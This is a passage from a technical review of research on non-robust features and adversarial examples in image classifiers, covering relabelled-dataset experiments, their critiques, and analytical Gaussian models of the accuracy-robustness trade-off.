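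Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with permuted labels. The permuted-label network did learn, since it agreed with the shifted labels on 65.5% of test images. With no strong non-robust signal available, it learned to label dogs as "frogs". These figures come from the end of training. Test accuracy was higher earlier, but Ilyas and colleagues had no fair way to choose a better stopping point because their validation images also came from the altered data.

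The same idea could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained separately on similar data will tend to learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network should also affect the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the permuted-label set made with the ResNet-50, and measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of each architecture. The examples more often fooled standard networks whose architectures had learned more from the permuted-label set. This was also true when they counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong class.

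Five architectures are a small sample, and some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both numbers. However, the relation is consistent with a counterexample. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

### Did robust features leak into the labels?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, along with replies. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, had independently repeated the experiments with relabelled adversarial examples and obtained the same effect. Nakkiran found that it was easy to reproduce and persisted under many changes to the settings. The disagreement was mainly about how to interpret the effect.

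Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the new networks might be learning from traces of robust features. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly, and in the random-label set that may be enough for the networks to learn from.

The reply to his comment gives a simple case. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are real cats and half are dogs. The attack pushes all of them towards "cat", so their values are 1.1 and −0.9, with an average of 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. The correlation is tiny but has the right sign, so a classifier that learns it would separate unaltered cats and dogs perfectly. With permuted labels, the images labelled "cat" are all dogs and have a value of −0.9. The attack's change is too small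 to reverse the sign, so a classifier that learns this correlation would mistake unaltered cats for dogs and dogs for cats.

To measure the effect, Goh took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier. Robustness can be proved exactly for linear features, and he proved it for an l2 radius of 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the altered datasets using only these features. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 23.5% with random labels and 6.81% with permuted labels, which is below chance.

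Leakage therefore accounts for part of the random-label result. Goh compared his 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet, and the one for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. His 23.5% is also a lower bound, since robust features from a deep network might leak more. But the radius he used was half the attack's budget, so a stricter definition of robustness could exclude some of his features. Ilyas and colleagues got 25.2% in their control with a robust network, which is also consistent with some leakage.

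Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They accepted the concern and said it was one of their main reasons for building the permuted-label set. Goh agreed that this set provided stronger evidence. The 43.7% is therefore much better evidence for useful non-robust features than the larger 63.3%.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

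Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations were not needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the data), reaching 63.1% test accuracy. From the 50,000 training images, he then kept only the 18,768 that this network misclassified and replaced their labels with its wrong predictions, leaving the images themselves unaltered. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

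In another version of the experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, then used it to label pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly, although its training data contained no digits. Adjusting the brightness statistics of the clothing images to match MNIST raised its accuracy to 94.5%.

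Wallace explained both results as distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. Even the first network's wrong predictions carry information about how it divides up the space of images, and a second network trained on enough of them can partly reconstruct that division. He saw the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case, in which the new network does well because it has recovered part of a good classifier. This explanation does not require the perturbations to contain anything special.

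Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network could not be copying the first network's weights, because the experiments worked across different architectures. They argued that it must be learning the first network's features, which was their own claim. For Wallace's photographs, they gave the example of a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It will label a horse on grass "frog", and the new network will learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true in the test set.

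In Wallace's dataset, the wrong labels depend on how the first network classifies the photographs, so ordinary visible features such as a green background can carry the information. In the permuted-label set, a fixed rule independent of any network assigns the labels, and the standard ResNet-50 influences the data only through a perturbation of length 0.5. Wallace showed that a network can learn from mislabelled data through visible features, but in the permuted-label set those features lead it away from the correct answer.

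His argument still gives some reason to be careful with the word "feature". The ResNet-50 classifies 95% of new images correctly, so anything that reproduced its decisions well enough would generalise too, whether or not one could describe it as a pattern in the data. Engstrom and colleagues responded with Nakkiran's counterexample, in which the perturbations also made the first network give the assigned labels, but a new network trained on them did not recover the first network's behaviour. Matching a good network's predictions is therefore not always enough, and the content of the perturbation matters.

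### Medical images

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT slices. They used 32-by-32-pixel images and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that common diagnoses do not dominate.

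Networks trained on the relabelled images beat chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides, they reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, they reached 81.62%, close to the 83.68% of an adversarially trained network. The accuracy of the networks trained on relabelled images fell to zero under AutoAttack.

Mouton and colleagues also compared standard and adversarially trained networks on test images with artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and changes in contrast.

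| Dataset and test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, unaltered | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), unaltered | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Non-robust features seem to help on images similar to the training images but to fail when the images change. On PneumoniaMNIST, however, adversarial training did not give the best accuracy on corrupted images.

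The study extends the CIFAR-10 finding to different kinds of images, but it used only random labels, so Goh's objection applies. Some of the above-chance accuracy may come from leaked robust features. Repeating the experiment with permuted labels would show how much. Mouton and colleagues tested a single architecture and note that artificial corruptions may not represent the differences between real hospitals.

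### Training a network to prefer non-robust features

If robust training suppresses non-robust features, the opposite procedure should encourage them. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) developed such a procedure in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* to protect the people whose photographs were used to train a face classifier.

The threat is a model inversion attack, in which an attacker with full access to the classifier uses an image generator to search for a face that the classifier assigns to a particular person. If the search works, the result looks like that person. This is similar to generating images from class scores, except that the generator keeps every candidate looking like a face. Torp and colleagues reasoned that a classifier relying on features people cannot see would give the attacker little information for reconstructing the person's face.

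Their method, Anti Adversarial Training, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y')\Big], \qquad y' \ne y.$$

The first term is ordinary training. The second picks a random wrong class $y'$, perturbs the image until the current network's output shifts towards $y'$, and then trains the network to label the perturbed image $y'$. Adversarial training would use the true label instead. The second term amounts to training on a random-label dataset like that of Ilyas and colleagues, rebuilt at every step using the current network, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

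Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on the FaceScrub face dataset, using the new method for a randomly chosen half. They counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate network recognised the intended person. The success rate was 84% for ordinary training and 6.5% for the new method. The networks trained with the new method were more vulnerable to adversarial examples, as one would expect.

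They kept the ordinary term because they could not get competitive accuracy on face recognition from non-robust features alone. This limits the CIFAR-10 result. Non-robust features can support accuracy far above chance, but they did not replace the visible features on this harder task.

Three existing privacy defences followed the same pattern, although they were not designed to. Across 18 networks, Torp and colleagues could predict the success of inversion almost entirely from accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) of 0.952. They had to use very small perturbations because every defence had zero robust accuracy at the usual budget of about 8/255.

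A low reconstruction rate can also mean that the attack's search got stuck. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that this happens often. Changing the attack's loss and raising its step size tenfold increased its success against NegLS, a well-regarded defence, from 10.5% to 69.2%. The 6.5% for Anti Adversarial Training came from the older, fixed attack, so it may overstate how much visible information the method removes.

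The follow-up also tested the link with robustness on defences and training methods outside the original 18 networks. The published formula fitted them poorly under the fixed attack, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.317. The fit rose to 0.740 with the adapted attacks and a different judge, which is the separate network that checks whether a reconstruction shows the right person. Smith and colleagues compared a standard judge with an adversarially trained one on the same faces, reconstructed from an adversarially trained classifier. The standard judge recognised the intended person 43.0% of the time, and the adversarially trained one 90.1%.

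## Two classification problems that can be solved by hand

Nobody can list the non-robust features of CIFAR-10, so the experiments with relabelled images had to infer them from what new networks learned. In a simple enough problem, the features are just the input numbers, and one can calculate what standard and robust training do with each. Tsipras and colleagues analysed one such problem, and Ilyas and colleagues later analysed another and also used it to study the direction of a robust model's gradient.

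### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input consists of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The first feature usually equals the label. The others are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the label.

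Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 still has mean $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$, because the random variation mostly cancels. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is correct with probability

$$\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d}) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%,$$

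where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This beats the 95% accuracy of the first feature.

Suppose an attacker has an l-infinity budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ and subtracts $0.06y$ from every weak feature. Each feature's mean moves from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. This shift is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1, but it also moves the average by 0.06, which is six of the average's standard deviations. The averaging classifier is then correct with probability $\Phi(-3)$, about 0.1%. The first feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

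### Why no classifier escapes the trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the features in a way that fully keeps both accuracy and robustness. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have in the other class. An attacked example of class $+1$ with $x_1 = +1$ therefore looks just like an unaltered example of class $-1$ whose first feature happens to be wrong, and a classifier that labels one correctly will mislabel the other.

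Let $A$ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose first feature matches the label, and $B$ its error rate on the rest. Its overall error rate is $e = pA + (1-p)B$. Under this attack, its accuracy is

$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, e,$$

where the inequality holds because $p \ge 1/2$.

With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%. Using only the first feature gives 95% on both measures, which meets the bound exactly. The bound applies to nonlinear classifiers too, and more training data would not help. It depends on the robust feature being imperfect, because if $p = 1$, the first feature alone gives perfect accuracy and robustness.

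### What each kind of training does with the weak features

Adversarial training works best when it drops features that lose more under attack than they contribute, as with the linear features compared earlier. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds $\eta$ to the correct class's score on average, but an attack with budget $2\eta$ subtracts $2\eta$. Each unit of weight on the first feature adds 0.9 on average, and the attack subtracts only 0.06.

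Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises examples that are misclassified or too close to the boundary. For $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$, standard training gives more than 99% accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives a classifier that uses only the first feature and whose standard and robust accuracy are both $p$.

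Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding weaker pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. Restricting the pixels is a linear counterpart of building the robust CIFAR-10 training set, but it doesn't require a robust network to filter the features.

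### Two Gaussian classes

In the problem of Ilyas and colleagues, a feature can be fragile because it varies very little within each class. Both classes have Gaussian (normal) distributions with the same shape but opposite means:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \Sigma).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the spread within each class. Here it is diagonal, and its entries are the variances of the individual features. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the training data most probable. It then predicts the class under which a new input is more probable, which reduces to

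$$\mathrm{sign}\left(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\right).$$

Each feature's weight is its mean divided by its variance, so a small variance can give a feature a very large weight.

For example, let $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$. The first feature has class means of $\pm 1$ and a standard deviation of 1. The second has class means of $\pm 0.2$ and a standard deviation of 0.1. Used alone, the second feature predicts the class with 97.7% accuracy, and the first with 84.1%. The standard weights are $(1/1,\ 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20)$.

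For any linear classifier of this kind, the accuracy and the robust accuracy under an l2 budget $\varepsilon$ are

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon \|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right).$$

With the standard weights, $w \cdot \mu = 5$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so accuracy is $\Phi(2.24) = 98.7\%$. The weights have length 20.02, so an attack with a budget of 0.3 lowers the correct class's score by 6.01. This is more than the score's mean of 5, so robust accuracy is only $\Phi(-0.45) = 32.6\%$.

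Ilyas and colleagues describe this vulnerability as a mismatch between two measures of distance. A change of 0.3 uses the same amount of the attacker's budget in either feature. The classifier in effect measures a change in units of each feature's standard deviation (the Mahalanobis distance), so a change of 0.3 counts as 0.3 in the first feature and 3 in the second.

Their Theorem 1 quantifies the mismatch for an attacker who has no fixed budget but pays a penalty, with weight $C$, for larger perturbations. The loss that this attacker adds is proportional to

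$$\sum_i \left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2 - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right],$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$. With $C = 200$, the first feature in the example contributes 0.01 to this sum and the second contributes 3. If both features had a variance of 0.505, which leaves the total variance the same, the whole sum would be 0.04. For a given total variance, equal variances always minimise the added loss.

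### What robust training changes

When Ilyas and colleagues solved the adversarial version of the problem, the learner still estimated the means correctly but arrived at a larger covariance. Their Theorem 2 gives it, for small enough budgets, as

$$\Sigma_r = \frac{1}{2}\Sigma + \frac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \frac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that falls as the budget grows. When $\lambda$ is very large, the formula reduces to $\Sigma$. As $\lambda$ falls, the term $I/\lambda$ adds more variance. It adds the same amount to every feature, which is proportionally the largest increase for features with little variance. The variance grows because the attack pushes each training point away from the mean of its class, which spreads the class out without moving its centre.

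Setting $\lambda = 4$, a value chosen only for illustration, changes the two variances in the example to

$$0.5 + 0.25 + \sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.457 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.005 + 0.25 + \sqrt{0.002525} \approx 0.305.$$

The weights become $1/1.457 \approx 0.69$ and $0.2/0.305 \approx 0.66$. The table compares this classifier with the standard one and two others. The last column gives the angle between each classifier's gradient and the line connecting the class means.

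| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.3 | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 32.6% | 76° |
| Theorem 2, $\lambda = 4$ | (0.69, 0.66) | 88.2% | 78.0% | 32° |
| Theorem 2, $\lambda = 9.2$ | (0.83, 1.36) | 90.5% | 77.1% | 47° |
| Best possible robust accuracy | (0.77, 0.65) | 87.8% | 78.0% | 29° |

In this example, $\lambda = 4$ corresponds to a budget of about 0.5 in the theorem, and a budget of 0.3 corresponds to $\lambda \approx 9.2$. The theorem slightly relaxes the original problem by letting the attacker meet the budget on average instead of for every input. The difference disappears as the number of features grows, but this example has only two.

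The last row uses an exact solution that Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) restate in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. It finds the shift $z$ within the budget that brings the class means closest together, measured in standard deviations, and sets the weights to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$. Here $z$ is about $(0.23, 0.19)$, which removes nearly all of the second feature's mean. Theorem 2 gives a somewhat different classifier because its attacker tries to make an input improbable for its own class rather than to get it misclassified.

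Robust training also changes where the errors come from. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits robust error into natural error, on unaltered inputs, and boundary error, on inputs that are classified correctly until an attack pushes them across the decision boundary. In the example, the standard classifier has 1.3% natural error and 66.1% boundary error. With $\lambda = 4$, these become 11.8% and 10.2%.

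### Gradient alignment

The input gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weight vector, whatever the input. The standard classifier's gradient, $(1, 20)$, points almost entirely along the second feature, although the class means are five times further apart along the first. With $\lambda = 4$, the gradient gives the two features nearly equal weight, and its angle to the line between the means falls from about 76 to 32 degrees. If the features were pixels, the robust gradient would look more like the difference between the average images of the two classes.

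Theorem 3 of Ilyas and colleagues generalises this, but only for the worst case. For a given covariance, the smallest possible cosine of the angle, over all choices of class means, is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Robust training lowers $\kappa$, in the example from 100 to about 4.8, so the largest possible angle falls from 78.6 to 40.8 degrees. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement for every pair of classes. If the means differ in only one feature, for example, both gradients are already perfectly aligned.

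This only partly explains why people can recognise the gradients of robust networks. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every input, whereas a robust network's gradient highlights the object in each photograph. The problem also specifies the features in advance, so it cannot show how a network learns them. And a gradient that points from one class mean to the other need not look like an object, which is why later explanations use the geometry of natural images.

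### Is the trade-off necessary?

Ilyas and colleagues gave a two-feature example with no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Many different boundaries separate the classes perfectly. Standard training uses both features and finds an accurate boundary, but small perturbations can push inputs across it. Robust training ignores the second feature, although it is predictive, and finds a boundary that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Non-robust features can therefore make a standard model vulnerable even when robustness would not reduce accuracy.

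The trade-off can also disappear for Gaussian classes. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) studies Gaussian classes with equal variance in every direction and an l2 attacker. For variance 1, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the optimal robust classifier as

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(x^\top \mu \left[1 - \varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2\right]_+ - q/2\right),$$

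where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $q$ is the log of the ratio between the frequencies of class $-1$ and class $+1$. If the classes are equally common, $q = 0$. As long as the budget is smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$, the formula then gives the same predictions as the standard classifier.

The choice of norm also matters. Dan and colleagues compare two problems in which the features have variance 1 and the attacker has an l-infinity budget of $6/\sqrt{d}$. In the first, every feature has class means of $\pm 6/\sqrt{d}$. In the second, one feature has class means of $\pm 6$ and the rest are useless. The problems are equally easy without an attacker. Under attack, no classifier can beat guessing on the first, while the best classifier for the second is almost perfect if $d$ is large.

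Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image datasets do not force a trade-off. They found that CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart in l-infinity distance, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They found similar results on three other datasets after removing a few duplicate or very noisy images. If the classes themselves are this far apart, assigning each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation because its weak features overlap and its first feature is sometimes wrong.

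However, building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, not just the training images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their distances describe the datasets, not the full distributions. In their tests, an adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. They raised the robust accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' training method from 48.58% to 52.32% by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed near 85%, compared with 93.81% for standard training.

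An accurate and robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. One coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so a learner can easily reach 100% accuracy. Learning the robust rule is much harder, because it can be any binary function on the corners of a high-dimensional cube.

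More data may narrow the accuracy gap between standard and robust training in some problems. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), the gap shrank as the training set grew. A follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), proves that robust self-training, which adds inputs labeled by a standard model to the robust training set, removes the gap in linear regression. But Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend on MNIST, where adversarial training improved accuracy with few images and reduced it with many. And *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for its Gaussian problems, a fixed loss of accuracy remains even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

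The classifier may also be too simple. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), Nakkiran argued that robustness can require a more complex classifier than accuracy does. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied classifiers of unlimited complexity in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They proved that if the most accurate boundary between two classes is smooth, the distance from it to the robust boundary is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the most accurate boundary can have corners, this bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

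Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but that result's bound covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues consider what happens as the budget becomes small compared with the scale of the data, while Tsipras and colleagues use a budget as large as the distance between the class means in each weak feature. The finite-data guarantee of Morris and colleagues needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so a budget of 0.1 would require more than $10^{4600}$ images.

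## Two challenges to the dataset experiments

In both solvable problems, the fragile features predict the label by construction. For photographs, the evidence for such features comes from the altered versions of CIFAR-10, and other researchers have questioned what networks learn from those datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features help only networks trained in one particular way. Nakkiran had shown earlier that an attack can succeed without adding any pattern that a new network could use to learn the true classes.

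### Training without labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of features by training classifiers on labelled images. Li and colleagues thought this too narrow, because a classifier can also learn a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone has added to the training images of one class. They proposed to call a feature truly useful only if it helps under several kinds of training. To test this, they used three methods of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images alone:

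- Contrastive learning makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image. The network learns to give these copies similar representations and to give copies of other images different ones.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of each image, and the network learns to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from images.

Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) by filtering images through a trained network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. For the non-robust sets, they capped the change to each image at an l2 norm of 0.5. They then trained a network on one of these sets, froze it, fitted a linear classifier to its representation using that set's labels, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

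The methods differ in accuracy even on natural images, so the results are ratios. A ratio of 1 means the altered set was as useful as the natural set for that method.

| Training set | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Supervised (with labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny ImageNet, robust | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
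| Tiny ImageNet, non-robust | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

With supervised training, the non-robust CIFAR-10 set was slightly more useful than the robust one. With the other methods it was much less useful, though not useless. The contrastive network reached about 78.5% accuracy after training on natural images, so a ratio of 0.433 corresponds to roughly 34% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

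Non-robust features extracted from a contrastive network also transferred poorly, giving 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but 18.7% with supervised learning. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks with the same architecture. This difference depends partly on the attack, however. Maximising the contrastive training loss lowered the contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas pushing each image's representation away from its original value lowered it to 33.2%.

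### Does a real feature have to help every learner?

The comparison between the robust and non-robust sets is uneven. In the non-robust set, an image labeled "truck" may still look like a photograph of a bird, with only a faint pattern supporting the label. A self-supervised network learns without labels, so it in effect trains on nearly normal photographs and should acquire a nearly normal representation. The linear classifier must then find the faint truck pattern in that representation. In the robust set, the label matches what the image shows, so the classifier can use any representation of visible objects.

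Self-supervised training also does little to make a network preserve faint patterns. Masked image modelling penalises squared pixel errors, and a perturbation of length 0.5 adds at most 0.25 to the total for an image. The ordinary variation in an image's 3,072 values comes to about 190 on the same scale, because CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. A network could therefore ignore the perturbation with almost no increase in its error. Contrastive learning trains the network to disregard changes in colour and cropping, which may also erase some faint patterns.

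Features can therefore fail under these objectives and still meet the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which requires only a correlation with the label. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of frogs still correlates with the label "frog", even if a network trained to fill in missing patches ignores it. The comparison with backdoors is also misleading in one respect. A backdoor helps only on images that contain the added mark, whereas the patterns the permuted-label network learned also helped it on unaltered photographs.

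Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for such results in their 2019 replies. They said that a dataset can contain useful non-robust features that some models don't learn, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn them.

Li and colleagues' results narrow the original explanation of transfer. Networks trained on similar data may not share non-robust features, because the features they learn also depend on the training objective.

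### The robust set under AutoAttack

Li and colleagues also re-tested the robust set, on which ordinary training had produced a partly robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues had measured that robustness with PGD, which can overstate it when the network's gradients are uninformative or the step size is poorly chosen. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, which reduces this risk because its two versions of PGD adjust their own step size, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks in the suite.

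In the version of the paper published in 2023, a network trained on the robust set kept 15.71% accuracy under PGD with an l2 radius of 0.5, but only 3.65% under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues concluded that the apparent robustness could come from testing with the weaker attack, and they questioned whether robust features exist in real datasets.

A later revision of the paper replaced these figures with much higher ones. It gives 18.93% under AutoAttack for the same test, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues found with PGD. At l-infinity 4/255, PGD and AutoAttack now differ by about two points (14.35% and 12.37%). The revision also shows that training details matter a lot, since randomly flipping and cropping the training images raised robust accuracy at l2 0.5 from 8.24% to 19.49%.

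The robust set gives supervised networks limited robustness and self-supervised networks practically none. Under l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, the self-supervised networks kept between 0.23% and 2.73% accuracy after training on the robust set, and between 0.22% and 3.41% after training on natural images.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran accepted that PGD adds useful features and asked whether an attack could avoid them. When PGD alters a picture of a dog so that a network classifies it as an aeroplane, for instance, a step may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Other parts of the same step may exploit quirks of one network's weights. PGD follows the whole gradient, so it combines both kinds of change.

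To isolate the accidents, he trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then searched within the usual kind of budget for the perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

where $f$ is the attacked network, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ are the others, $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true class. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer. The second penalises any change that makes the other networks less confident in the right one. Making the dog bluer would reduce the first term but increase the second, provided that the other networks also associate blue with aeroplanes.

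Nakkiran tested the result on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the search, and counted a transfer only if this network predicted the same target class. He also repeated the permuted-label experiment with each kind of perturbation. In the table, "true" and "shifted" show how often the new network predicted the correct label and the next class in order, respectively.

| Attack and budget | Fools attacked network | Transfers | After training: true | After training: shifted |
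|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, l-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, l2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The network trained on his perturbations mainly learned to call dogs "frogs", so it scored below the 10% expected from guessing. It learned nothing about the true classes from the perturbations, although they had fooled the attacked network on about 99% of images. That success rate also shows that such perturbations are easy to find.

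Nakkiran's replication with ordinary l-infinity PGD also qualifies the original result. Engstrom and colleagues stressed that their permuted-label network relied more on faint patterns than on visible ones. Nakkiran's network agreed more often with the shifted labels, so this preference depends on the set-up. But its score of 23.7% is still far higher than a network using only visible shapes would get.

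The second term in Nakkiran's loss may strengthen faint patterns of the true class. A dog labelled "frog" would then carry extra dog patterns, which a new network would also learn to associate with "frog", and this could partly explain the low score on true labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a version with random labels, in which neither the visible object nor any added pattern of its class predicts the assigned label. Training on the non-transferring examples gave 11.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while training on ordinary PGD examples gave 62.0%.

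### A fragile classifier for black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a problem that produces adversarial bugs, which exploit quirks of one trained network, even though the data seem to offer nothing else to exploit. Every image is either all white (pixel values near +1) or all black (near −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

A linear rule that checks whether the image is light or dark withstands l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9, because every pixel is at least that far from zero. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image.

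About 1,000 of the training labels were wrong. Only the pixel noise distinguishes a white image labelled "black" from a white image labelled "white". To fit both, the network must change its output sharply over very short distances, which leaves it vulnerable elsewhere. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

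He acknowledged that he knew of no satisfactory definition of a non-robust feature. He considered the definition of Ilyas and colleagues empty because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, which is similar to Goh's point about contaminated features. He claimed that the squares have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition based only on the geometry of the data.

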